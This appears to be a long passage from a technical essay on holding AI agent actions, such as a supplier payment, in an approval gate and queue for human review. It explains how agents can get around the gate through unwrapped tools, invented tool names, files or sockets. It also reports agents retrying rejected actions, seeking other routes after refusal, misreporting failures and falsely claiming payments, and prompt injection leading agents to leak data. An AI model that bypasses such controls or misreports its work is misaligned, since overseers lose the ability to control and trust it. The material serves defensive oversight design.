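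A short wrapper around each tool, 22 lines long in Python, contacts SoundGate before the tool acts. It sends an identifier for the run, a key for the action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a reviewer has rejected this action, refuse it.
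4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The wrapper lets the tool act only after a release. LangGraph still starts parallel nodes together, but a payment in one of them now has to wait for release. If a worker thread is still running after its run is cancelled, SoundGate refuses any payment it attempts. Other work continues because SoundGate holds only the action, not the run.

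With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 live runs leaked. It also blocked every violation that Khan had found in the six frameworks, and the same kind of wrapper worked with Temporal. To see whether the gate blocks legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with every write approved automatically. All 20 writes went through, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds per write, in conversations that took more than half a minute. Saving each decision to disk before replying raises the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. Either delay is negligible compared with the time a person takes to review a payment.

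SoundGate doesn't replace the queue. It deliberately doesn't save held actions to disk, so a crash erases them. This is safe because the tool has to make a new request before it can act, but the proposal is lost if the agent's process has ended. SoundGate also recognises duplicates only within one run. If a new run proposes the same invoice, the queue or the bank has to catch the duplicate.

The gate can detect a change to the amount or account number only if the key includes them. If the key identifies only the invoice, a call changed to use a different account could use the same approval. Khan suggests, as one option, building the key from a hash of the arguments, so that a changed call gets a new key and is held again.

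The gate also has to verify who made a decision, because the agent's process needs to contact the gate and might otherwise approve its own payment. SoundGate accepts a decision only if it includes a code computed from a secret, which should be available to the reviewer's tool but not to the agent. If the gate is down, the wrapper blocks payments, so an outage delays them but doesn't release them.

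### What the formal verification covers

Khan's proofs cover a mathematical model of the rules in SoundGate's core, not the program that runs. One proof shows that the rules work when requests arrive one at a time. A program called a model checker then tried every order in which requests, decisions and cancellations can arrive in a small system. Its largest check had four runs with three actions each and covered about 75 million states without finding a violation. A further proof extends the result to any number of runs and actions.

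Khan checked the program against the model by running the same 12 million random operations on both, and the results never differed. This is strong testing but not a proof, as Khan acknowledges. A separate tool checked the program's code for errors that arise when two simultaneous requests conflict.

The effort exposed two bugs, and Khan fixed both. In the first, a tool could resubmit a held action with the approval requirement switched off. The gate released the action but left the old entry pending, so a later approval would have released it a second time. In the second bug, a late rejection left an action recorded as both released and rejected.

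The proofs don't cover the network code, the operating system or the wrappers. Their guarantees also depend on every tool waiting for a release before it acts. This condition is called complete mediation, and proving the gate correct doesn't show that it holds.

### Closing the other paths

A tool that a developer forgot to wrap acts without contacting the gate, much as the stray token at PocketOS gave the agent a way around any gated tool. Khan describes several measures against this:

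| Measure | What it controls | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around each tool | The effects of that tool | Tools that nobody wrapped |
| Automatic check of the source code | Direct calls to known tools outside a wrapper | Calls chosen while the program runs, and code in outside libraries |
| Isolated network for the tool process | All its network connections | Files, shared memory and local messages between programs |
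| Filter in the operating system's kernel | Connections and messages to any address except the gate's | The same local channels |
| Kernel limits on files and local channels | File writes, shared memory and local messages | Anything the limits permit |

The wrapper and the code check depend on developers being careful, and when they miss a tool, its action goes through unnoticed. The operating system enforces the other three. If a process can reach only the gate's address, an unwrapped tool's connection fails with an error the developer can see, and no unapproved payment goes through. Khan ran the five Python frameworks in an isolated network, where all the repairs still worked and the kernel blocked the unwrapped connections. In a separate test, an unconfined tool got past the gate by writing a file, using a local socket and sharing memory. The kernel limits, once applied, blocked all three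 routes.

These tests used scripted plans, so they needed no connection to a language model. A real agent usually needs one, and engineers have to consider what else could pass through that connection. A process that can reach only the gate also can't contact the bank to make an approved payment, so the executor, which holds the bank credential, needs its own network route.

Withholding the credential helps when strict network rules aren't practical. An agent that researches suppliers on the web may need to reach thousands of sites, possibly including the bank's, but without the credential it can't make a transfer there. The agent could still upload data to sites that require no login, so it should run in a separate process from the one that handles confidential invoices.

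The model can also bypass the gate by calling a tool that doesn't exist. In 117 of 1,000 runs through one provider, Llama 3.3 called such tools, including one for creating a replenishment order. If the runtime passes unknown names to a general-purpose handler, it might carry out the call without sending it through the gate. Khan recommends wrapping that handler like any other consequential tool or having it refuse unknown names.

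## What the agent does while an action waits

A gate can hold the $4,200 payment without stopping the agent that proposed it. The agent has made a tool call, which normally returns a result before the agent's model writes the next step. That result affects whether the agent moves on to other invoices, retries the payment or tells the supplier that the money is coming.

### The pending reply

If the runtime returns an error, the agent will probably treat it as an obstacle to get around. In an incident that Agyemang and colleagues describe, the agent sent its rejected draft five more times and then switched to the command line. Errico warns that after a refusal an agent may look for another way to reach the same result instead of reporting the problem. A success message would be worse, because an agent waiting on a payment would mark the invoice as paid and notify the supplier. The runtime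 therefore needs a separate reply for a pending payment.

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes such a reply in a work-order system for businesses, where 20 of the agents' 85 tools require approval. When a call needs approval, the system saves it, sends a request to an approver and immediately replies to the agent with a flag that confirmation is required, an identifier for the pending approval and an estimated waiting time. The agent can then work on other tasks, inform the user or plan an alternative. Once the approver decides, the system notifies the agent and either resumes the saved call or passes on the approver's reasons for rejecting it.

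The confirmation flag is ambiguous by itself. In Pan and Hou's example of creating a maintenance ticket, the preview of the ticket carries the same flag, and there the agent can confirm and create the ticket without anyone's help. An agent used to such previews might try to confirm a queued payment too. A separate status avoids the confusion. For the invoice, the reply could look like this:

| Field | Contents |
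|---|---|
| Status | Pending review |
| Identifier | Q-0417 |
| Effect so far | None; the bank has received nothing |
| Reason | The supplier's account changed recently |
| Steps on hold | Mark the invoice as paid; send the payment notice |
| Instruction | Continue with other work; do not propose this payment again or pay the invoice another way |
| Decision due | 9 October, 17:00 |

Fixed code can fill in every field from the queue record. The reason can be short because the agent has nothing to correct here, and an attacker who controls the agent could use a detailed explanation of the rule to adjust the next attempt.

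The instruction is necessary because Pan and Hou allow the agent to plan an alternative. Looking for another meeting room while one awaits approval is harmless, but the alternative to a pending payment may be a second payment of the same invoice. The model may ignore the instruction, so the gate should look up the invoice number and, if the payment has already been proposed, return the existing identifier instead of creating another record. Pan and Hou's tools already do something similar for completed changes, using idempotency keys that last 24 hours by default.

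Pan and Hou compared their interface with a conventional one on 50 tasks, using the same model. The agent completed 44 tasks with their interface and 32 with the conventional one, and it recovered from 8 of 11 errors versus 2 of 16. Their interface's replies include evidence and suggested next steps, which probably helped. But the two interfaces differed in many ways, and the test did not measure approval waits separately, so it provides little evidence about how agents behave while an action is pending.

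A decision can also arrive after the agent's run has ended, in which case a new run has to read it from the queue. Even in a run that lasts for days, the reply marking the action as pending may drop out of the model's input as newer messages replace older ones. The runtime can keep this information in the input by adding a short list of pending actions at regular intervals.

### Which work can continue

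Errico's specification, AARM, has rules for what happens around a deferred action, one that the gate holds because it lacks information:

- If another action needs the deferred action's output, the gate must defer that action too.
- Actions that don't need the output should go ahead.
- The system must keep track of the order of deferred actions relative to other operations.
- The operator sets a limit on how many actions one session may have deferred at the same time, and beyond it the system must deny further actions.
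- The operator also sets a time limit. When it runs out, the system denies the action by default and must never let it through.

AARM's list for actions that await a person's approval is shorter. It requires the gate to hold the action, send the request to an approver with the full context, and enforce a time limit, but it doesn't cover the agent's other work. A payment that waits for a reviewer raises the same problems as one that waits for a database, so a review queue should follow the longer list.

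The order of queued actions matters even when none of them uses another's output. Suppose the agent proposes to correct a supplier's postal address and then to send a contract there. If a reviewer approves sending the contract first, it goes to the old address. The queue should release the contract only after a reviewer has approved or rejected the address change.

Holding back only the steps that use a blocked action's output is not enough. While a payment waits for review, the agent can still write "Your invoice has been paid", because that takes only the supplier's name and the invoice number, which it already has. A gate that tracks only the flow of data would let the agent send this notice while it is still false.

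*HALO* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) defines dependence in a way that covers this case. It describes a runtime protocol for agents that return several outputs at once, tested mainly on drones. In the paper's example, an agent returns a notice to the operator, a sensor report, a flight command, and a status message that should go out only after the flight command. If the map changes and the flight command is no longer safe, the protocol withholds the command and the status message but still delivers the notice and the sensor report.

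Let V be the set of outputs in one response. For each output *e*, let L(e) be true if its own conditions hold, and let P(e) be the outputs it requires. HALO keeps the largest subset A of V for which

e ∈ A only if L(e) is true and P(e) ⊆ A

To find A, the program removes every output whose own conditions fail, then every output that has lost something it requires, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each requirement also specifies a stage that the required output must reach. For instance, the status message stays pending until the flight command reaches "dispatched". If the command fails permanently, HALO cancels the message.

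The same method sorts the accounts agent's remaining work:

| Step | What it requires | While the $4,200 payment waits |
|---|---|---|
| Pay another supplier, whose account is unchanged | Nothing from this payment | Goes ahead |
| Write the monthly spending report | Nothing from this payment | Goes ahead, listing the invoice as unpaid and awaiting review |
| Mark the invoice as paid | The payment has reached "done" | Waits |
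| Send the "invoice paid" notice | The payment has reached "done" | Waits |
| Pay a second invoice to the same new account | Nothing from this payment, but the same doubt applies | Enters the queue as a separate record |

The notice has to wait until the payment is "done", because the bank can still refuse an approved payment. The monthly report can go ahead only because the agent can truthfully describe the invoice's current status in it. If the report had to include the final balance after all payments, it would have to wait too.

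Park and colleagues replayed recorded model responses to compare HALO with simpler rules. HALO kept all 248 outputs that were still valid, while a rule that rejected the whole response kept none. Checking each output separately also kept all 248 but let through all 70 dependent outputs whose prerequisites were gone. An existing rule system made the same initial decisions as HALO when given the same conditions and dependencies. The benefit in those initial decisions therefore comes from declaring dependencies, which a team can do without adopting HALO. The work is a preprint, and it tested whether the protocol follows its own rules but not whether people find the surviving outputs useful.

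The agent proposes dependencies in a structured response, and HALO checks them against a catalogue that the designers wrote. HALO does not infer dependencies from free text. A company could specify in its catalogue that every "payment notice" message requires a completed payment, but if the agent writes an ordinary email that mentions the money is on its way, that rule won't apply. Requiring the agent to use a fixed template for payment notices reduces this risk, and so does holding every message to a supplier whose payment is queued.

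### Limits on recovery and on the number of held actions

When HALO blocks an action that someone could correct, it records the reason, the information that needs updating, and the output that a new proposal may replace. Park and colleagues call that output the *replacement scope*. A new proposal can replace only the blocked output and must pass all the checks again. Everything outside the scope keeps its status.

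In the invoice example, the scope is the one payment to this supplier. If the reviewer asks for a corrected proposal, the agent can return one with the old account number. It can't use the request to change another payment or rewrite a report that has already gone out. Without such a limit, an agent told to "fix the problem" may redo the whole batch, including payments the bank has already made.

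AARM's limit on deferred actions covers a different failure, in which a single fault sends many actions to the queue. Suppose a faulty import marks the accounts of 60 suppliers as changed, so every payment to them is queued. Finding the faulty import is more useful than collecting 60 records. With a limit of 20, the agent has to stop after the twentieth deferred payment and report that something is wrong. Errico lets the operator set the limit.

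Taken literally, the rule denies every further action, including harmless ones. Denying only actions that would otherwise join the queue would make more sense. Dependent steps also count toward the limit. If the agent proposes a payment, a ledger update and a notice for each invoice, ten invoices produce 30 held actions. Storing the later steps inside the payment's record, as in the earlier example, keeps the count at ten. An agent that starts a new session for each invoice would never reach the per-session limit, so the queue's size limit has to stop it.

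### What agents do after a refusal

Most research on how agents respond to blocked actions concerns denials. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the wording of a denial matters. Its gate checks tool calls against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Five Qwen models of different sizes each handled 278 simulated customer-service tasks, for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, under each of two conditions. In one, a denial said only that the call had not run. In the other, it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

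| | Bare denial | Denial with the rule and a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct denied actions | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents made about 1.6 blocked calls per distinct action with the bare denial and 1.4 with the hint. The increase in recoveries is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but the small rise in completed tasks could be (p = 0.13). Recoveries rose from 3 to 10 for the largest model, stayed at 5 for the smallest and fell from 9 to 8 for another.

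Even with a hint, agents recovered fewer than 10 percent of denied actions. Many of those actions should never happen, so the low rate is less bad than it sounds. Of the 1,702 blocked calls in both conditions, 313 broke a prohibition that no further step could satisfy, such as the ban on cancelling a non-refundable ticket. Hints help when the agent can supply what is missing, for example by looking up an order before changing it.

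Sankar and colleagues also had a program search for small corrections to denied calls. It found a permitted correction for 88 of the 252 denials caused by wrong argument values, usually within milliseconds. In 64 cases the correction sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran afterwards, so the agents never received these corrections. In the invoice case, the nearest permitted payment might go to the supplier's old account. That would follow the rules but be wrong if the supplier really had moved banks. A program could attach the corrected call to the queue record as a suggestion for the reviewer, but it shouldn't run the call.

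*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) goes further than a hint and gives the agent the next call that the rules allow. If an agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago before checking the distance, the reply contains the rule and the distance check with both cities filled in. These suggestions come from a written manual, which a language model translates into formal rules once, in advance.

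Their main measure is the share of tasks an agent completes correctly in all five attempts. On a set of business operations tasks, this share rose from 62 to 77 percent for GPT-5.4 mini and from 64 to 72 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a set of banking tasks, it rose from 0 to 76 percent for Llama 3.1, an older and weaker model. Some gains were small, such as Haiku's rise from 23 to 26 percent on retail tasks. Anand and colleagues report that guards without such guidance often left agents repeating blocked calls. They also found that Llama 3.1 sometimes couldn't act on the written advice, so a clear pending reply may not be enough for a weak model.

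MENTOR prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is still open, until the agent reaches a limit on the number of calls. This needs to change before MENTOR can work with a queue. If the accounts agent has to pay every invoice before it may finish, a queued payment leaves it unable to stop even when it has nothing useful to do. The required step should therefore pass to the queue, so that the agent can finish its run while the task stays open under the record's identifier.

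Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, trained a guard model, Tri-Guard, for tasks that mix a legitimate request with a planted instruction. It reads the agent's plan before each tool call and chooses whether the agent should proceed, revise the plan or refuse the task. For a revision, it outputs feedback on what to leave out, the agent plans again, and Tri-Guard checks the new plan. If the agent runs out of attempts, the tool call doesn't run.

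Across four agents and two kinds of planted instruction, attacks succeeded in 74.45 percent of cases without a guard and 10.42 percent with Tri-Guard. The completion rate for legitimate tasks rose from 28.45 to 68.60 percent. The choice of guard affected task completion more than attack success. When the agent was Qwen3-32B and the planted instruction was in the user's request, attacks succeeded in 9.75 percent of cases with an earlier guard in the same framework and 11.57 percent with Tri-Guard. But the agent completed 1.33 percent of its tasks with the earlier guard and 60.83 percent with Tri-Guard.

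The earlier guard's standard hint was "Perhaps you should try other safer tool calls". This would be bad advice after the gate has queued a payment, because the agent might try to pay some other way. A system should send feedback when the agent can correct the action itself. When only a person or an outside source can resolve the doubt, the system should send a pending reply, and the agent should leave the action alone.

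An agent may also keep proposing blocked actions despite feedback. Anthropic's Claude Code counts the blocks, and after three in a row or twenty in one session, it goes back to asking the user to approve actions manually. An accounts agent that runs overnight has no user to ask, so it would have to pause and alert someone. Its counter should include denials and repeated proposals of a pending payment, but not new payments entering the queue, since a busy agent may properly queue twenty in a day.

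### Completing the evidence

While a payment waits, the agent can collect information that helps the reviewer decide. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with forced holds in which gathering the missing evidence resolved all 14 recoverable runs, and the two unrecoverable runs went to a person. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A method that fails one time in six would still have about an 8 percent chance of resolving all 14 recoverable runs.

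For the $4,200 payment, the agent could look up earlier invoices, the original contract and the history of changes to the supplier's account. The runtime should add these documents to the record, as it did with the invoice, and leave the proposed call unchanged. Copies from the runtime are safer than the agent's summary, because Anand and colleagues saw agents invent facts that would have satisfied a rule.

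More evidence shouldn't release this payment automatically, because someone may be impersonating the supplier. If the agent emailed the sender to ask for confirmation, an impostor could confirm the request. The gate would also have to check that email, since it would be a new outside action.

### Telling people that an action is pending

An agent can misinform its user even when the gate works perfectly. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) found that agents presented silent tool failures as empty results in 56.6 percent of cases. If a payment tool returned nothing after the gate had queued a call, an agent might report that there was nothing to pay. The figure covers failures that gave the agent no signal, so it doesn't predict how often agents would misreport an explicit pending reply. But it is a good reason never to return a blank result for a queued call.

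A gate on tool calls doesn't check what the agent writes in its answer. In Sankar and colleagues' tests with planted instructions, attacks whose harm lay in the text of the response still succeeded in 30.2 percent of customer-service and travel cases with the gate, compared with 41.0 percent without it. In the invoice case, the agent can falsely write "I've paid the supplier" without calling a tool, and a manager who believes it may not look at the queue until the supplier complains.

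The application should therefore show the status itself, using fixed code that reads the queue record. For example:

"The $4,200 payment for invoice INV-2291 has not been sent. It is waiting for review by the accounts department, which is due to decide by 9 October at 17:00. The reference number is Q-0417."

The agent shouldn't describe the waiting action as "submitted", "scheduled" or "processing", because a reader may think the money is already moving. It also shouldn't promise approval. The displayed status should change when the record does, so that a user who returns on Friday doesn't rely on what the agent wrote on Tuesday. If the record expires, the message should describe it as expired, not rejected.

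At the end of a run, the agent's summary should list completed, pending and refused actions separately. If 39 invoices went out and one is in the queue, an agent that reports "I processed 40 invoices" leaves the reader unaware that one is pending. The application can compare the summary with the records and add any pending action that the agent left out.

Telling the supplier that the payment is under review is itself an outside action, and if the new account belongs to a thief, it warns the thief that someone has noticed. But a genuine supplier has good reason to ask when the money will arrive. The agent should therefore pass such questions to the reviewer, who can answer them in the same phone call they use to check the account.

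## How well people review queued actions

The queue holds the $4,200 payment until a reviewer approves or rejects it. If the reviewer approves it without looking closely, the thief still gets the money a few hours later. The harm a queue prevents therefore depends on how often reviewers recognise a bad action.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts for the August 2026 post that announced auto mode as the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

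The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers stopped about 17 percent of commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of this table follow by subtraction:

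| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught 15 percent of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5 percent of the 116 it missed. If their mistakes had been independent, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. Multiplying the two error rates would therefore overstate the protection from using both.

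A company ran this study on its own product and published it to explain why the product would stop asking people by default. The testers worked on code that wasn't theirs, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. They saw the dangerous command while trying to finish something else, whereas a reviewer in the accounts department opens the queue to make a decision. The post also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random time, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent may partly reflect differences between sessions.

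The August post also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the study. This matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, partly fills this gap. In the evaluation it describes, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by employees and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. It also says that auto mode can't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and the August post likewise recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves.

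### Prompts, plans and records

Anthropic found that, in normal use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. Neither figure measures how well they review. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, approving 97 percent could be right, and a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. But the gap suggests that people who routinely approve prompts still reject other kinds of request.

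Plans and prompts differ in both what they show and how often they appear. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed the public documentation of 21 production agent systems, 15 of which ask for approval while the agent works. Most prompts in those 15 systems are for a single command and show little more than its text. The less frequent requests show the most detail, such as a before-and-after view of a file or an outline of a whole plan. People may therefore reject more plans because they see fewer of them, because they understand them better, or both.

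Like a plan, a queue record is self-contained, and the reviewer can open it when ready. But the person who rejects a plan usually asked for the work and knows what they wanted, while the accounts reviewer may never have seen the agent's task. Reviewing forty records in a row may also start to feel like answering forty prompts.

No published study seems to have shown reviewers the same actions both as mid-task prompts and as a batch of records. Two independent studies come closer than Anthropic's, because their participants' only task was reviewing.

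In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreaching ones. A second group decided on only ten actions, including all seven overreaching ones, because a model had approved the other eight. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the overreaching actions, so reviewing fewer actions didn't make people noticeably more careful.

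A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only 39.6 percent of overreaching actions. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. All three groups reported feeling about equally in control.

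Yan's figures count any action outside the request, harmful or not. In the group that decided on everything, 88 percent allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21 percent allowed it to announce the user's trip publicly. The 59.6 percent therefore can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 13.6 percent. The people and actions were also different, and more than a third of Yan's actions were ones reviewers should stop.

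Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what reviewers do with more information. In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing both what is in the file and what the user asked for.

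Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe actions. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
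| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the effect of rearranging it is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last screen than with the log, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

These results support writing full queue records, but reviewers using even the best screen approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions. Half of all actions in the test were unsafe, and a real queue would contain a much smaller share. If the same error rates applied to 1,000 actions, 20 of them unsafe, reviewers using the best screen would approve about 5 unsafe actions and reject about 139 safe ones. Reviewers who rarely see an unsafe action would probably approve more of both the safe and the unsafe ones.

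### What the review screen shows

The reviewer has to see the exact action, because an agent's description of it can be wrong. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the step the agent described and the step it carried out. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) saw the same error in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. An agent logged that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

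Reviewers can't always judge a command by its text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command that runs a setup script. Whoever approves the command also approves everything in the script, so the review screen has to show the script's contents or, better, the changes it will make. Of the 290 incident reports in that study, 105 involved a weakness in user review. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to decide.

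For the $4,200 payment, the screen could look like this:

| Part of the screen | Contents |
|---|---|
| Why the gate stopped it | The supplier's account changed recently, and nobody has confirmed the change |
| Exact action | Pay $4,200.00 to the new account, with the number in full |
| What is different | The old account number, beside the new one |
| Evidence | The invoice, the purchase order and the message announcing the change, each with its source and time |
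| If you approve | The bank sends the money, and the company may not get it back |
| If you say no | The supplier stays unpaid; the invoice is due on 9 October |
| Other options | Pay the old account, ask a colleague to decide, or phone the supplier first |
| The agent's reason | "Invoice matches purchase order 880 and is due on 9 October" (unverified) |

The gate's reason comes first because people find faults more easily when something points to them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, visibly failed, or contained a defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while highly confident. A forged invoice is a hidden defect because it matches the purchase order and nothing breaks when the company pays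 it.

The agent's own reason comes last, so that the reviewer can read the payment and its evidence and form a view before seeing the agent's. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its classifier reads so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Including those messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at recognising unauthorised actions. A person may need some of the agent's account to understand the task, and participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies felt lost without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

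The screen should also state what happens if the reviewer rejects the action. If rejection seems to have no consequences, reviewers may turn down genuine payments whenever they feel unsure. If it seems certain to anger a supplier, they may approve too much. Often the best response is to change the action rather than approve or reject it. For example, a reviewer who can restore a supplier's old account number can pay the supplier without sending the money to a thief.

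Few systems offer that choice. Wang and colleagues found that the most common arrangement lets the user allow or deny an action, with an option to remember the answer. LangChain also lets the user edit the action first. Remembering the answer reduces interruptions, but each use widens what the agent may do without asking, so a queue for high-harm actions shouldn't offer that option. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

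A better screen can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the last of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, 12 participants found errors faster with a redesigned screen, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. A company testing its review screen should therefore count the bad actions reviewers catch instead of asking them whether they like the screen.

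### Misleading content and missing evidence

Some of what the reviewer reads may come from someone who wants the payment approved. The screen should display this material as plain text, without working links, and keep it visibly separate from the fields that fixed code fills in. Otherwise, the reviewer could mistake a sentence in an invoice for a message from the company's own system. The phone call to the supplier is still necessary with any screen design, because the documents in the record could all agree and still be false.

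Statements about consequences also need a reliable source. In Hossain and colleagues' design, a separate program records which files the agent read and wrote, and works out what an outgoing file contains. The agent can't edit this record. In a test on 120 steps that broke the user's instructions, the program flagged 107, missed 7 and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other 6. Among the 80 steps that made sense only when considered with earlier ones, it flagged 69 with a complete log and 51 with a partial one.

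Such a program should therefore tell the reviewer what information is missing. "The source of this attachment is unknown" gives a reviewer something to investigate, while a blank field suggests that nothing is wrong. One sentence may also be too short to explain a complicated history. When the problem spanned several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the consequence screen and 7 of 30 with the plain log. Nobody tested how they would respond to a confident but false statement, and Hossain and colleagues say that study is needed next.

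### How many reviewers a queue needs

A queue can receive more actions than its reviewers have time to review carefully. If the gate queues 40 actions an hour and each takes 3 minutes to review, that is 120 minutes of work every hour, enough to fully occupy two people.

Two people are still not enough. They could keep up only if a record arrived exactly every 90 seconds and each took exactly three minutes to review. Real records arrive in bursts. Any time reviewers spend idle between bursts is lost, and they have no spare capacity to make it up, so the backlog tends to grow without limit.

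*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in high-risk fields, describes the backlog with a simple rule:

Q_{t+1} = max(0, Q_t + A_t − K)

Here Q_t is the review time still needed for the waiting records at the start of an hour, A_t is the review time that new records add, and K is the time reviewers have. If two people each spend 50 minutes of the hour on review, K is 100 minutes. If A_t averages 120 minutes, the backlog grows by about 20 minutes of review time an hour, and about 53 records are waiting after eight hours.

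A third reviewer changes the situation completely. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, applies a standard formula for the average wait before review begins:

W_q = P_wait / (cμ − λ)

λ is the number of records arriving per hour, c the number of reviewers, and μ the number each can finish in an hour, here 20. P_wait is the chance that a new record finds everyone busy. The formula assumes that records arrive at random and that review times vary widely around their average. With three reviewers it gives:

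| Records per hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 1.3 minutes |
| 50 | 83% | 4.2 minutes |
| 58 | 97% | 28 minutes |

The last eight records an hour add far more delay than the ten before them. A small change to the routing rule can therefore overwhelm reviewers who were keeping up the day before, so whoever changes the rule also has to check staffing.

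*Little's law* gives a quick way to estimate delay from the size of the queue:

L = λW

L is the average number of records in the queue, including those under review, and W is the average time a record spends there. If 80 records are open and reviewers finish 40 an hour, a record takes about two hours on average. The law holds however irregularly records arrive, as long as the queue's long-run averages settle. With two reviewers in the example above, the averages never settle, so the two-hour estimate would be out of date by the afternoon.

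These calculations assume each review takes three minutes, but tired reviewers speed up. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people checking AI output and finds that when their attention becomes scarce, the best workflow has them check fewer items and spend less effort even on risky ones. Participants in Yan's study who decided on all 18 actions spent about 8 seconds on each. At that pace, one person could clear 40 records in under six minutes, and the backlog would look healthy even though the reviews were rushed.

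A short queue therefore does not prove that actions are being reviewed well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking the time spent per record, the age of the queue and the share of actions that reviewers override. If the load exceeds the maximum, the company should slow the flow of new actions, pause less important agents or add reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* caps the hours of review, which protects reviewers' attention but lets the backlog grow, so the cap works only if something also limits how many actions enter the queue.

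The same framework recommends putting known bad records into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. The accounts department could add a few fake invoices with changed account numbers each week, marked so that the executor would refuse to pay them. Unlike the approval rate, the results show how often reviewers catch bad records, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 test records could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. How high the rate has to be depends on how much harm a wrong approval would do compared with a delay.

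### Named reviewers and second approvals

If a bad payment goes out, the company needs to know who approved it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for companies that run agents on Amazon's cloud, recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the action, the decision, and when the request and the answer arrived. A shared login such as "accounts team" defeats the purpose of the log because it doesn't identify the person who made the decision. The guide also recommends a route to another reviewer if the first is away.

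*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording such decisions. Each reviewer digitally signs their decision and can record a reason for any edit. A reviewer can also abstain, which the log distinguishes from silence or a missed deadline. This means the accounts reviewer doesn't have to guess when they can't tell whether a contract allows a payment. The protocol is a draft, and recording decisions well doesn't by itself improve them.

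Recording the reviewer's name also makes it easy to blame them for a failure of the design. A reviewer with 8 seconds and a one-line summary could not have caught the forged account. The log should therefore show the evidence on the screen and how many records the reviewer had already handled that day.

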